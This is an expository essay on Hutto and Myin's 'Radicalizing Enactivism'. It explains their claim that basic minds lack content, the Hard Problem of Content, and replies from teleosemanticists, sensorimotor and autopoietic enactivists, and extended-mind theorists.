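# Hutto and Myin's Radicalizing Enactivism: The Case for Basic Minds without Content

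## What does the book claim, and how can a mind be directed at the world without content?

*Radicalizing Enactivism: Basic Minds without Content* (2013) is a philosophy of mind book by Daniel Hutto, of the University of Wollongong, and Erik Myin, of the University of Antwerp. They argue that animals, infants and adults perceive things, move skilfully and otherwise deal with their surroundings without representing the world as being any particular way. They hold that thoughts that can be true or false come only with language and shared practices of telling the truth. Hutto and Myin call this position Radical Enactive (or Embodied) Cognition, or REC, and take it further in a second book, *Evolving Enactivism* (2017).

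REC opposes the standard view in cognitive science that cognition necessarily involves content, which Hutto and Myin abbreviate to CIC. On this view, when a frog catches a fly, light from the fly produces a state in the frog's visual system that stands for something small at a certain place. Further processes use that state to work out where the tongue should go, and the frog catches the fly if the state is right. In *A twofold tale of one mind*, a later defence of REC, Myin and van den Herik (2020) trace the view's appeal to the flexibility of behaviour, since its supporters reason that an animal without inner information about how things are could only repeat fixed reactions.

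Enactivism is a family of views on which a mind consists in an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, not in an inner picture of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* traces the term to *The Embodied Mind* (1991), in which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch described cognition as the "bringing forth" of a world that matters to the organism. Sucrose, for instance, is food only because bacteria and other creatures can live on it. Some enactivists have since built on the book's idea that living things produce and maintain themselves. Others, above all Alva Noë, hold that perceiving depends on practical knowledge of how sensations change as one moves. Hutto first proposed the radical version in 2005 as a correction to Noë's. It adds little to the other versions, keeping their emphasis on activity and dropping whatever in them still presupposes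 content.

### Content and directedness

Hutto and Myin use "content" in a fairly demanding sense, to mean what a state or sentence specifies about how things are, so that it can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. Myin and van den Herik give the example of someone who judges that it is raining in all of Hatfield. The judgement is false if part of the town is dry. When it rains there, the soil gets wet. The wet soil is specific to the rain, in that this rain and nothing else made it wet, but it does not specify that it is raining and cannot be mistaken.

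A representation is a state that has content and plays its role in a system because of that content. A street map helps a driver get to the station because of what it shows about the streets. If the driver folds it up to stop a window rattling, the map still has its content, but that content doesn't explain why the window is quiet.

Philosophers say that a state or activity has intentionality when it is directed at something. This sense of the word has no special connection with intending to act. Many philosophers have treated intentionality as the same thing as content. John Haugeland, in a passage quoted in *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality*, wrote that "to have intentionality is to have (semantic) content". Hutto and Myin deny this, holding that "there can be intentionally directed cognition and, even, perceptual experience without content" (p. x).

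The frog illustrates what this could mean. It turns towards a passing fly, follows it, and shoots out its tongue. In a plain sense, all this activity concerns the fly. It can also go wrong, because the tongue may fall short or the fly may veer off, and then the frog goes hungry. A person who asserts "Snow is white", by contrast, attributes a colour to snow, and the colour of snow settles whether the assertion is true, whatever the speaker gains by making it. A false statement about snow might still win the speaker a bet. The speaker can therefore meet a practical standard while failing the standard of truth, or the reverse. On Hutto and Myin's view, only the practical standard applies to the frog. In a 2017 post introducing their second book, they write that basic cognition has targets but does not specify them in any way that could raise the question of truth. They call this minimal directedness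 "Ur-intentionality".

Cases in which an animal seems to get something wrong, and not merely to miss, are harder. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles, snakes and baboons. Suppose a monkey gives the snake call on seeing a garden hose. Myin and van den Herik accept that an observer may describe the call as false, but argue that this description explains nothing about the monkeys, who never assess one another's calls for truth and whose only standard of success is not being eaten. This argument is not decisive, because a signal could be inaccurate even if the animal that gives it cannot recognise the inaccuracy. An opponent can say that the call is *for* snakes, and that this alone makes a call at a hose incorrect. Whether a biological purpose can yield conditions of accuracy is part of what Hutto and Myin call the Hard Problem of Content, and examples of this kind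 cannot settle that question.

They have a further reason for preferring targets to contents. The fly the frog snaps at is also a small dark moving object and a piece of food. A description in language presents a thing in one of these ways and not another, even when all of them fit. Philosophers call this feature intensionality, with an s. A person can believe that there is a small dark object on the table without believing that there is food on it. Nothing in the frog's behaviour or evolutionary history seems to pick out one description as the frog's own. Anyone who credits the frog with content therefore has to explain which content it has. If the frog simply targets the thing in front of it, this question does not arise. Hutto and Myin accordingly offer a biological account of "responses involving only intentionality" (p. 80, quoted in Froese's 2014 review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*).

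### Two claims about representation

The standard picture combines two easily confused claims, which Myin and van den Herik later distinguished as the P-claim and the E-claim. The P-claim is that the main phenomena a science of the mind has to explain, such as perceiving, remembering and controlling movement, are contentful. The E-claim is that the states that explain these phenomena are contentful too.

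One can hold either claim without the other. A philosopher might think that the frog sees the fly as being in a certain place, but that a mechanism without content produces this seeing. A neuroscientist might agree that catching a fly is neither true nor false and still posit states in the frog's brain that represent the fly's position. Hutto and Myin reject both claims as general truths about cognition. In their abstract of the book, they deny both that processes manipulating contents underlie basic mentality and that basic mentality is "inherently contentful".

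Hutto and Myin reject the P-claim but still accept that many phenomena have content, as memory shows. An animal approaching a tree may relive an earlier occasion when a dog rushed out from behind it. On REC, this is remembering without content, and it can be like seeing the scene again, with nothing to indicate when or where it happened. A woman who recalls that she wore a green dress on her eighteenth birthday has a memory with content, since she is making a claim about her past and photographs could prove her wrong.

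Myin and van den Herik are harsher on the E-claim. They allow that contentful activities can explain what people do: a pupil acts as she does because a teacher told her to, or a man carries out a plan he made earlier. But they understand telling and planning as things that people do over time. They do not accept that contentful representations inside the head explain anything, whether in frogs or in adults thinking in language. This is where REC conflicts most directly with cognitive science as practiced, and where the contrast between the frog and the speaker helps it least. At most, that contrast shows that an activity can have a target without being true or false. Hutto and Myin need a separate argument to rule out the inner representations that neuroscientists posit.

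### Cognition as interaction

REC replaces inner representation with interaction. Hutto and Myin defend strong versions of two theses, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. According to the Embodiment Thesis, basic cognition consists of patterns of interaction between an organism and its environment over space and time. According to the Developmental-Explanatory Thesis, the organism's history of interactions and its present surroundings shape and explain these patterns.

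Hutto and Myin's Embodiment Thesis holds that mentality "literally consists in" the ways in which organisms interact with their environments (p. 7), and that basic cognition is organismic activity, "nothing more or less" (p. 11). The usual view accepts that a frog needs eyes, muscles and flies to catch anything, but places its cognition in the brain, between sensory input and motor output. For Hutto and Myin, the frog's turning changes what reaches its eye, which changes how it turns next, and this whole loop is the cognition. They conclude that there is no reason to think that anyone could, "even in principle", isolate one portion of the activity as the properly cognitive part (pp. 11–12). They allow that phenomenality, the felt character of experience, might be an exception and depend on a narrower base (p. 8). Froese, who is otherwise sympathetic, finds this exception puzzling because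 the book presses the thesis so hard everywhere else.

Hutto and Myin's second thesis is that an organism interacts with its environment as it does because of its past encounters, which have left it with certain habits, know-how and skills. A cognitivist would typically cite stored knowledge that the organism consults or applies.

If cognition is interaction, however, it is not obvious what makes it *about* anything. Mohan Matthen presses this point in his *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*. If you wrestle with a man who happens to be the tallest in Regina, Saskatchewan, you are wrestling with the tallest man in Regina, whether you know it or not. Wrestling relates you to the man himself, not to him under some description, and Matthen counts it as mere interaction rather than intentional direction. He also recalls Aristotle's question of how perceiving differs from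 simply being affected, as when the sun warms one's hair. The same question arises about how the frog's snapping differs from the warming of hair.

Hutto and Myin's answer appeals to natural selection. Frogs snap at flies today because doing so fed their ancestors. That history makes flies the target of the response, even when the tongue misses. The warming of hair in the sun has no such history. The idea comes from theories that use biological function to explain content, but Hutto and Myin keep the appeal to function without claiming that it gives the response content. This answers Aristotle's question, since it separates directed responses from mere effects and allows for directed responses that fail.

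It does less for Matthen's other worry, that things *seem* a certain way to a perceiver. Hutto and Myin grant that they do. They call creatures with basic minds "aspectual respondents" (p. 121), to whom things look or feel some way although the creatures represent nothing as being so. Roberts (2013), in a review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, doubts that this is enough. He argues that if perceptual experience has no conditions of correctness, it becomes hard to say what distinguishes an illusion from seeing things as they are. Hutto and Myin object that the usual account of illusion, as misrepresentation, credits experience with propositional content and relies on sophisticated powers of interpretation (pp. 124–125). That criticism may be fair, but Roberts concludes that, on their view, creatures with only basic minds could not undergo illusions at all, and he suspects that the same would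 follow for adult humans. This is a real difficulty for the view, because the frog's failures are easy to redescribe as failures to eat, whereas a line that looks longer than it is need not frustrate anything the perceiver is doing.

### Where content begins

Hutto and Myin deny content only to basic minds, meaning the cognition that animals, infants and adults have independently of practices of asserting, questioning and correcting. They accept that minds can have content once they have taken part in such practices. People keep their basic cognition after they learn to talk, and most of what adults do in walking, reaching and looking remains basic. Hutto and Myin distinguish their position from a "really radical" enactivism on which no cognition involves content. Alksnis (2016), in a review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, complains that by stopping short of that view they exempt language from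 their own argument.

Myin and van den Herik insist that a person has only one mind, although the phrase "basic minds" suggests two and the book's preface describes minds shaped by culture as "built atop" basic ones (p. ix). They use "basic" and "content-involving" to describe activities in their settings. They give the example of a designer who doodles absent-mindedly. Her drawing has no content, although she learned to draw through a good deal of verbal instruction. If someone asks her what the Eames lounge chair looks like and she sketches it, she is using the drawing to answer a question, and she can be wrong, for example by drawing a Rietveld chair instead. By the same test, some speech lacks content, since a person who says "Hello" has described nothing.

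The first of the book's eight chapters states the radical position, and the second compares it with less radical enactivisms. Chapter 3 argues that contentless interaction can account for a large part of what humans and animals do. Chapter 4 presents the Hard Problem of Content. Chapters 5 and 6, "CIC's Retreat" and "CIC's Last Stand", argue against the more modest positions, chiefly about perception, that defenders of content fall back on. Chapter 7 argues that basic minds include the environment from the start, rather than only sometimes extending into it, and chapter 8 discusses consciousness. Chapter 4 is the most important because it gives the argument against contentful inner states, which the frog example could not provide.

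## Why does the book deny that natural information can supply content?

Cognitive scientists often say that the eye picks up information about the surroundings and that the brain then processes it. If this information already had content, a frog's brain could make a representation of a fly out of what reaches its eye. In chapter 4, Hutto and Myin argue that it has none. They coin the name "Hard Problem of Content", an echo of the hard problem of consciousness, for the difficulty of explaining how informational states could have content. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

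1. Content has truth conditions, or at least conditions under which it is accurate.
2. The only notion of information that natural science supplies is covariance, a reliable link between two states of affairs.
3. Covariance has no truth conditions.
4. Natural information is therefore not content.

A tree normally adds one ring a year, so the number of its rings covaries with its age. Froese notes in his review that the rings are informative for anyone who knows about this link. A forester who counts eighty rings can conclude that the tree is eighty years old, and this conclusion may be false. The rings themselves do not represent the tree as being eighty years old. Trees sometimes grow two rings in one year, and botanists call the extra one a "false ring", but only someone who counts it as a year makes a mistake.

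Few philosophers dispute that covariance lacks truth conditions. Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, criticizes much of the chapter but gives further reasons to accept this premise. One is that covariance runs in both directions, so a tree's age covaries with its rings, yet nobody thinks that the age represents the rings. Another is that a representation can be about something that does not exist, whereas two things must both exist to covary. Salis (2022), in *The given and the hard problem of content*, observes that the two camps agree on the premise but disagree about what follows from it.

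The restriction to covariance comes from explanatory naturalism, which requires a theory to explain mental properties using the resources of natural science, without presupposing those properties. Roberts sets out the dilemma this creates for the representationalist. If information is only covariance, it is not content, and a brain that receives it receives no message about the world. Otherwise, the representationalist must treat content as a basic property of some physical systems, as David Chalmers treats conscious experience. Content would then be natural but unexplained. Hutto and Myin conclude that there is "no naturally occurring contentful information" from which brains could form representations (p. 70).

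This conclusion applies only to covariance itself, the raw material from which content might be made. Something can have properties that its parts lack, as a house has a shape that none of its bricks has. Hutto and Myin therefore still have to show that nothing an organism does with covariance could turn it into content.

### Similarity, control and organisation

Miłkowski objects that there are kinds of natural information other than covariance. One is structural similarity, in which a model shares a pattern of relations with what it models, so its user can reason about things that are out of sight. Another is control information, the difference a signal makes to what its receiver is ready to do. A stereo's power light has only two states but can affect many of the owner's later choices, while a screen full of text makes little difference to someone who cannot read.

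Hutto and Myin's list of kinds of natural information is therefore too short. But lengthening it doesn't produce content, as Miłkowski himself says, because two things can be alike without either representing the other, and a signal can change what a receiver does without being true or false. Similarly, Hutto and Myin argue in a post on the natural origins of content that structural correspondences are plentiful in nature and have no built-in standards of correctness. Miłkowski thinks biological function has to supply the rest of what content requires.

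Hutto and Myin infer that a theory of content needs a kind of information "meatier than covariance" (p. 69). Matthen, in his *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*, denies that this follows. Suppose Sally believes that it is raining and that if it is raining, the match is off. We expect her to conclude that the match is off, but covariance doesn't explain why. She could have one state that reliably accompanies rain and another that reliably accompanies the truth of the conditional without the two producing a third. Matthen's explanation is that human beings are built so that their beliefs interact in ways that fit the logic of the information they carry. He thinks states have content because they belong to such a system, and that the information itself can still be plain covariance.

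He thinks that the visual system works this way too. Some cells respond to circles, some to lines and some to ovals, and a brain area specialised for faces becomes active only when these shapes are arranged in the right way.

Matthen is right about the inference, but organisation alone is not enough for his own proposal. A combination lock opens only when all its wheels are in the right positions, and each position covaries with how someone turned the dial, yet the lock represents nothing. Sally differs from the lock because her beliefs have logical relations to one another, and implication is among the properties that Hutto and Myin say covariance lacks (p. 67). A system can respect "the logic of the information" only if the information already has a logic. Salis describes a parrot that squawks "that's red" at red things but draws no consequences. For Wilfrid Sellars, whom Salis follows,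 the parrot lacks a place in a social practice of giving reasons. Matthen thinks that perceptual systems don't need such a place, but he too uses biological function to specify what kind of information is relevant.

### What a function adds

Teleosemantics is the attempt to derive content from biological function. In these theories, chiefly those of Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, the function of a state or organ is the effect that explains why selection favoured it. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, so pumping is their function, and a heart keeps that function even when it stops beating.

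Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, use automatic headlights to illustrate how a signal can have a function. A sensor's state covaries with the light around a car and switches the headlights on when the light drops below a threshold. So far, this is like the tree, in that one thing reliably goes with another. But the designers put the sensor there to help the driver see the road, which means it can fail. If a leaf covers the sensor at noon and the headlights come on, something has gone wrong, whereas nothing has gone wrong when a tree grows an extra ring.

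Hutto and Myin would call the signal at noon a failure rather than a false report that it is dark. A stopped heart also fails at its job without being false. Hutto and Myin grant that many inner states are reliably caused by features of the surroundings, tend to produce certain effects, and were selected because of both facts (p. 62). In their view, such a state may still have only the function "to guide a system's responses", not to represent how things are (pp. 62–63).

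Dretske answers that some states have the specific function of indicating something. In Miłkowski's example, a pattern of activity in the visual pathway has the function of indicating what is in view. When someone hallucinates, the activity occurs without the thing it is supposed to indicate, and so it is false. Miłkowski thinks this solved the Hard Problem decades ago, at least in principle. In the comments on Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *Radicalizing Enactivism? Not Yet…*, Hutto warns that the word "indicate" may already presuppose content. If it means only covariance, Dretske has covariance plus selection and still has to explain how together they yield content.

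Mann and Pain defend Millikan's theory instead. On their reading, functions create a new relation, which Millikan calls a mapping, rather than being added to an existing covariance. In the honeybee's waggle dance, the dancer and the watching workers have evolved together. The workers find food when the dance corresponds in a certain way to the food's location, so how they respond determines which correspondence the dance ought to have. The dance's truth condition is the state of affairs it ought to correspond to, namely food at a particular place, and the dance is false when there is no food there. Covariance, by contrast, measures how often dances and food have actually occurred together.

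This theory can also explain accidental correctness. Mann and Pain point out that a sender can misfire and still produce a signal that matches the world. In the car, a loose wire might trigger the signal just as the car enters a tunnel, so the signal fits the darkness even though the sensor has malfunctioned. Or the sensor may detect the darkness correctly while the headlights stay off because a bulb has blown. Whether the signal matches the world is therefore separate from whether the parts work or the driver can see. There is no comparable distinction for a heart, which is a good reason to call the signal at noon false and not merely a failure.

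Hutto and Myin accept that correspondences explain why behaviour succeeds, but they write in their post on Ur-intentionality that "biological normativity does not equate to norms of truth or accuracy". Myin, commenting on Piccinini's post, argues that a correspondence without content "will do all the work, at a cheaper cost". Mann and Pain complain that other critics of teleosemantics never specify what truth requires beyond a standard of matching. Hutto and Myin do name a further requirement, citing Huw Price's description of language users, who "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves".

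Bees do not bind themselves to anything, but requiring them to do so is stricter than the demand the argument began with. According to the book's preface, "there is content wherever there are conditions of satisfaction", a line Hutto quotes to show how liberal a notion of content the book targets. By that definition, the bees' dance has content if biology settles which condition it ought to match.

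### Meat and unspoiled meat

Hutto and Myin deny that biology can settle what content an inner state has. Suppose that a predator's ancestors only ever came across fresh meat, and selection preserved an inner state that sent them towards meat. One can equally say that it sent them towards fresh meat, since both descriptions fit every meal they ever had. A descendant then finds a rotten carcass and goes into the same state. The state is true if its content is that there is meat, but false if its content is that there is fresh meat.

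The objection comes from Jerry Fodor. Explanations by selection are, in Hutto and Myin's words, "transparent (i.e. extensional)" (p. 79), meaning that they remain true when we replace one description of a thing with another that fits it equally well. Content is intensional, so the same replacement can change it. Evan Thompson, in a 2018 review of *Evolving Enactivism*, cites Fodor's version, in which selection depends on how many flies a frog eats and not on how anyone describes them.

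A defender of Millikan can reply that the relevant condition is that the meat is wholesome, because the state spread when the meat fed the animals, and rotten meat would not have fed them. The same reasoning rules out "small dark dot" as the content of the frog's signal. Mann and Pain accordingly count the signal as true if the dot is a fly and false if it is a shadow. But this doesn't decide between "fly" and "food". If a pellet of frog food were flicked past the frog, the signal would be false if it meant "fly" and true if it meant "food".

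Mann and Pain also discuss a case from John Haugeland, in which birds avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. The birds' detector also responds to a pattern of red and green stripes on harmless butterflies. Haugeland denies that the whole species mistakes stripes for yellow, because only how the detector normally works could make yellow its target, and it normally responds to both yellow and stripes. He thinks objective error requires perceivers who are committed to objects behaving consistently. Mann and Pain reply that this commitment might itself depend on functions. Millikan's theory also allows a simpler reply, that the signal is about poison and is false of any harmless butterfly.

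Their main reply is that a theory of content need not deliver intensionality. Fred reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died, and feels only mild interest. Then the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, a well-loved neighbour, has died, and he is upset. He does not know that they are the same man. The two beliefs have the same truth condition but different effects, and followers of Gottlob Frege conclude that content must include a way of presenting the man. Millikan instead holds that Fred has two mental structures, or "unicepts", for the same man, each connected with different names and memories. The beliefs differ because they use different structures, and their content can consist of truth conditions alone.

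This answers a demand for modes of presentation. It helps less with the predator example, because "meat" and "unspoiled meat" give different truth conditions that happened to coincide in the past, rather than two ways of thinking of one truth condition. To exclude one of them, Mann and Pain have to rely on what the receiver needs, and the frog example shows that those needs can fit more than one truth condition. Hutto and Myin's objection is therefore better as a complaint about indeterminacy than as a demand for modes of presentation. It is also less damaging in that form, because a signal whose truth condition is vague between flies and food can still be clearly false of a shadow.

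Hutto and Myin mention a proposal to accept all the descriptions together, so that the frog represents something small, dark, moving and nutritious that is also a fly. They reply that such a content explains at most why the frog has the response, not how the response works, and that we need not ascribe it. This changes their objection from whether biology can fix a content to whether content explains anything.

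Dretske's theory relies on lawful connections as well as on what happened in the past, so it raises a different difficulty. Hutto objects that such information is nested, since a signal that something is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. Cameron Buckner, in the comments on Piccinini's post, answers that Dretske can choose the most specific information. The theory would then be unable to decide only between properties that can never occur separately, and Buckner knows of no case in psychology where a researcher had to distinguish such properties. Hutto conceded that the book's case against Dretske might need sharpening.

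Fodor's objection does not directly apply to his own asymmetric dependence theory, which makes no appeal to selection. Suppose that horses on dark nights sometimes cause the thought "cow". On Fodor's theory, the thought still means *cow*, because horses would not cause it unless cows did, while cows would cause it even if horses did not. Roberts is surprised that the chapter does not discuss this theory. He allows that Hutto and Myin may think their case against covariance covers it, but they would have to show this, since Fodor added the dependence condition to improve on simpler causal theories.

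### What remains of teleosemantics

Hutto and Myin keep much of Millikan's theory but reject its appeal to content. They consider a version on which the world holds no contents for organisms to consume, and organisms instead create content by how they use signals (pp. 75–76). They note that this is close to other enactivists' talk of organisms generating meaning, but they reject the creation of content too. The resulting view, teleosemiotics, holds that selection explains why a response is directed at certain things but does not give it truth conditions. Thompson credits Peter Godfrey-Smith with proposing the idea in 2006, though not under that name. Selection does not favor one description of the frog's target over another, but this is no problem for teleosemiotics, which requires only that the frog's response have a target.

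Hutto and Myin also appeal to selection to answer Matthen's objection that mere interaction, such as wrestling, is not yet directed at anything. But hearts have a history of selection too, and a heart is not directed at blood in the way a frog is directed at a fly. Millikan distinguishes the two cases by requiring a signal between a sender and a receiver. Hutto and Myin can adopt that requirement or appeal to the activity of the whole animal. They hint at the second option in their post when they describe "living, adaptive agents" that do not respond slavishly to stimuli, but they do not say how much flexibility directedness requires.

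Thompson doubts that bare targets are enough. In Thompson's view, an object stands out for an animal in ways that depend on the animal's body and skills, so even basic cognition has a mode of presentation without inner representation. Thompson objects that Hutto and Myin argue only against representations and never show that basic cognition lacks this kind of mode of presentation.

Since both sides accept the same signals, functions and correspondences, the dispute may look merely verbal. Piccinini asks whether cognitive scientists could keep their theories and call the states "schmepresentations". Hutto answers that discovering cognition without content would change the field significantly, because most representationalists hold that content plays an explanatory role. Mann and Pain think the dispute with Millikan is more than verbal only because Hutto and Myin require content to be intensional.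 If Mann and Pain are right that content need not be intensional, the two accounts of the frog differ in little more than their use of the word "true". Hutto commented on a draft of their paper, but he and Myin do not appear to have published a reply. In a paper accepted in 2024, Pain and Mann combine Millikan's theory with accounts based on structural resemblance.

Hutto also makes a more modest claim for the Hard Problem than the chapter's rhetoric suggests. In the comments on Piccinini's post, he says that the book offers no conclusive argument against representation. Its point is only that, until someone has a working theory of content, nobody can use the supposed need for content to rule out enactivism. He agrees that scientists may posit representations without first explaining them in natural terms, just as, Miłkowski observes, experimenters rely on measurement without first giving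 a theory of it. This version of the argument can withstand most of the objections. It gives enactivists a reason to pursue their programme, but it does not establish that basic minds lack content.

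## What does the book find wrong with milder enactivism and the extended mind?

Others rejected the picture of the mind as an inner model of the world before Hutto and Myin did. The two share much with earlier enactivists and with defenders of the extended mind, but they argue that most of these allies still rely on content somewhere and so still face the Hard Problem of Content.

### Perception as practical knowledge

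Sensorimotor enactivism, which Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë proposed in 2001, explains perception by the perceiver's practical knowledge of how sensation changes with movement. Someone looking at a tomato sees only the side facing them, yet the whole tomato seems to be there. On this theory, that is because they know, in a practical way, that moving would bring the far side into view. O'Regan and Noë also explain why seeing feels different from touching by the different ways the two senses respond to movement.

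Some experimental evidence supports this emphasis on movement. Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, cites work by Mark Wexler in which people judged depth and shape differently depending on whether they moved themselves or something else moved them in the same way. Hutto and Myin can accept this result, because it shows that activity matters to perception without showing that knowledge does.

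Hutto and Myin object to the knowledge that the sensorimotor theory attributes to perceivers. Hutto first raised this objection in *Knowing What?* (2005), against a version of the theory that Myin had written with O'Regan and Noë. In the 2013 book, Hutto and Myin complain that sensorimotor theorists describe perceivers, or their brains, as "making assumptions, predictions, and judgments" (p. 26). Knowing how a tomato's look will change could mean knowing *that* it will look larger from closer up. Such knowledge is true or false, so it has content. Froese shares the worry and points out that supporters of predictive processing, who hold that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input, have readily restated the sensorimotor theory in terms of inner representations.

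Hutto and Myin replace the knowledge with a history of interaction. Perceivers need not know anything about how things change as they move, because past encounters have attuned them to these changes. Hutto and Myin accept that in perception "there is a certain way that the world is phenomenally experienced" (p. 87). Seeing a tomato may lead someone to believe that it is red, but only the belief, not the experience, attributes redness to the tomato and can be false.

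Roberts objects that without sensorimotor knowledge, Hutto and Myin cannot explain perceptual constancy. As someone walks round a table, the outline its top projects to the eye keeps changing, but the table still looks the same shape. Sensorimotor theorists say that people perceive the constant shape because they understand how its appearance varies with their movement. Roberts finds no replacement for this explanation in the book. He concludes that, on Hutto and Myin's view, only creatures with language could see the shapes and sizes of things.

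That conclusion is too strong. A monkey reaching for a nut can open its hand to the right width whether the nut is near or far, although a distant nut casts a smaller image on the eye. The monkey is responding to the nut's real size, and its history of reaching for things could explain how. Hutto and Myin have a harder time explaining why the nut also *looks* the same size at both distances. The sensorimotor theory at least offers an explanation, whereas they say only that things look some way to the perceiver.

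Roberts also objected that if experience has no conditions of correctness, there is no clear difference between an illusion and seeing things as they are. Froese suggests a partial answer, quoting a 2014 chapter in which Myin and Jan Degenaar attribute dreams and mental imagery almost entirely to the perceiver's past interactions rather than to present stimulation. Seeing a tomato, unlike dreaming of one, involves the tomato itself. REC would then fit with disjunctivism, the view that accurate perception and hallucination are different kinds of state. This answer works for dreams, but not for a straight stick that looks bent in water, because the viewer is in contact with the stick.

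Noë first answered the book publicly in a 2020 talk, published as *The enactive approach* (2021). He replies that he always meant the knowledge to be "implicit, practical, and non-propositional", and available to animals without language. Jason Stanley and others hold that all know-how is knowledge of a proposition, so that knowing how to swim, for instance, is knowing that such-and-such is a way to swim. Noë answers that nobody can know a proposition without understanding it, and that understanding is partly a practical ability.

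If Noë is right about this, his appeal to knowledge does not reintroduce content. But then it is unclear how his practical knowledge differs from Hutto and Myin's attunement. Noë keeps the word "knowledge" because he does not want to reduce the mind to something non-mental, and he doubts that explanations like those of physics or chemistry will ever succeed for perception. Hutto and Myin want an account that uses only the resources of natural science. Here they disagree with Noë more about naturalism than about content.

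Noë also makes the broader charge that Hutto and Myin react against representationalism without rethinking it. He thinks the chief problem about the mind is presence, the fact that the world shows up for people and animals. In his view, Hutto and Myin assume that a full experience of the world would need content, deny that basic minds have any, and so leave animals with sensations that do not present the world to them. They argue that because no contentful structures in the head underlie watching a sunset, the watching itself has no content. Noë objects that this follows only if whatever an experience is about must be represented in the head, which enactivists deny.

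In Myin and van den Herik's terms, Noë is accusing Hutto and Myin of rejecting the P-claim merely because they reject the E-claim. That inference would be invalid, but they have another argument for the same conclusion. If nothing in nature supplies truth conditions, an animal's watching lacks them just as its brain states do. This argument makes no assumption about what must be in the head, though it is only as strong as the Hard Problem of Content.

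Hutto and Myin replied to Noë in the same year with *Re-affirming experience, presence, and the world* (2021), which rejects his claim that REC denies all three. The book supports them, since it describes basic perception as "phenomenally charged and intentionally directed" (p. 13). Noë therefore exaggerates when he takes them to imply that nothing shows up for an animal without language. But he had anticipated this defence, and argues that the directedness they allow is too thin. They describe organisms as "set up to be set off by" things around them (p. 19), which sounds to him more like a robot than an animal looking for nuts. This criticism has force because, although Hutto and Myin do say that the world appears some way to animals, a history of selection and interaction can also produce a reflex that involves no experience.

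### Living things and their worlds

Autopoietic enactivists, including Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo, ground the mind in life. "Autopoiesis" means self-production. In a bacterium, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane that encloses them, and they would stop without it. Some changes therefore help the bacterium stay alive and others threaten it. Wheeler (2015), in *The Revolution will not be Optimised*, explains that such a system is also adaptive if it can change its behaviour to improve its situation, as a bacterium does when it swims towards sugar. Autopoietic enactivists call this sense-making and regard it as a basic form of cognition.

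One of Hutto and Myin's two misgivings is about the claim that organisms "bring forth" a world. If perceivers construct the world they perceive, but not out of perceptual content, it is unclear what constructing it involves. Froese, who writes as an autopoietic enactivist, admits that early texts invite this worry. In 1987 Humberto Maturana and Varela compared a living system to the navigator of a submarine, who knows only the instrument readings and for whom beaches and reefs do not exist. They wanted to show that an organism can manage without representing its surroundings. But the comparison still treats the mind as shut inside the organism, and Froese thinks that anyone who does this while rejecting representation will end up saying that the mind constructs its own world.

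Thompson's recent defence of "bringing forth" avoids this problem. He points to niche construction, in which organisms build nests and dams or change the soil and the atmosphere, and so literally make part of the world they live in. This involves no content, and nobody denies that animals alter their surroundings, but his claim about perception is more controversial. When the eyes move along a straight line, the stimulation they receive stays the same, whereas a curve produces a different pattern. Thompson argues that what counts as straight for a perceiver is this stable pattern, which belongs to the perceiver and the surroundings together. He can therefore tell Hutto and Myin what the perceiver contributes without mentioning content. But the straightness of a table's edge then becomes partly a fact about whoever is looking at it, which Thompson accepts and a realist about shape will not.

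Hutto and Myin also worry that words like "sense-making" and "interpretation" put very simple organisms too close to human beings. They place the behaviour of basic minds somewhere between mindless mechanism and planned action, and prefer to speak of "informationally sensitive responses to natural signs" (p. 78). Froese concedes that autopoietic enactivists have sometimes used careless language, but replies that Hutto and Myin leave the main terms of their own theory undefined. They write of "interest-driven ways of responding" (p. 36) without saying what an organism is or what gives it an interest. Autopoietic enactivists can say that a living thing has interests because it must keep producing itself or die.

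Hutto and Myin might answer that natural selection determines an organism's interests, so that a frog has an interest in whatever fed its ancestors. Froese objects that past selection cannot explain how a response works in the present. This misses their purpose, since they use selection to explain what a response is directed at, and can leave how it works to physiology. But Froese's criticism succeeds in another respect, because selection does not explain what makes the frog a single individual for whom things can go well or badly.

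Self-production is not enough by itself either. A bacterium needs water as much as sugar, but it may never do anything to find water, so its needs alone do not explain what its behaviour is directed at. Froese recommends combining autopoiesis, to explain why anything matters to an organism, with Hutto and Myin's arguments, to keep content out of the explanation. The main obstacle is that he restricts minds to living things, whereas Hutto and Myin discuss insects and simple robots in much the same terms (pp. 41–43).

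### The notebook and the extensive mind

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. Their argument relies on functionalism, the view that a state counts as mental because of the role it plays, whatever its material or location. Wheeler, who defends the extended mind, gives the example of a calculation that someone does with pen and paper on Monday and in their head on Thursday.

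Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that tools like the notebook help Otto think but are not part of his thinking. They hold that cognition involves representations whose meaning does not derive from other representations or from anyone's intentions. Otto's written words are not representations of this kind, because they have meaning only through the conventions of English.

Hutto and Myin think this debate has reached a stalemate because both sides treat cognition as the processing of content and argue only about where it happens (pp. 135–136). They also object that Clark and Chalmers still start from a mind in the brain, which reaches into the world only on special occasions. On REC, a frog's cognition includes the fly from the start, and Hutto and Myin call such minds extensive rather than extended. REC then has to explain how people come to think without outside support. Hutto and Myin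 hold that "coupled activities are the ultimate basis of the decoupled ones" (p. 153). A child, for example, may first add with written figures and only later learn to do it in the head.

They express this idea in the Equal Partner Principle, which gives the brain's contributions to basic mental activity no priority over those of the environment (p. 137). They contrast it with a Senior Partner Principle, on which "only brains bring mentality to the party". In *Extensive enactivism*, Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin (2014) compare perceiving to driving. A car's engine is inside the car, and tampering with it changes how the car drives, but so does the state of the road. Nobody concludes that driving takes place inside the car. Similarly, discovering that perceiving depends on mechanisms in the brain does not show that it takes place there.

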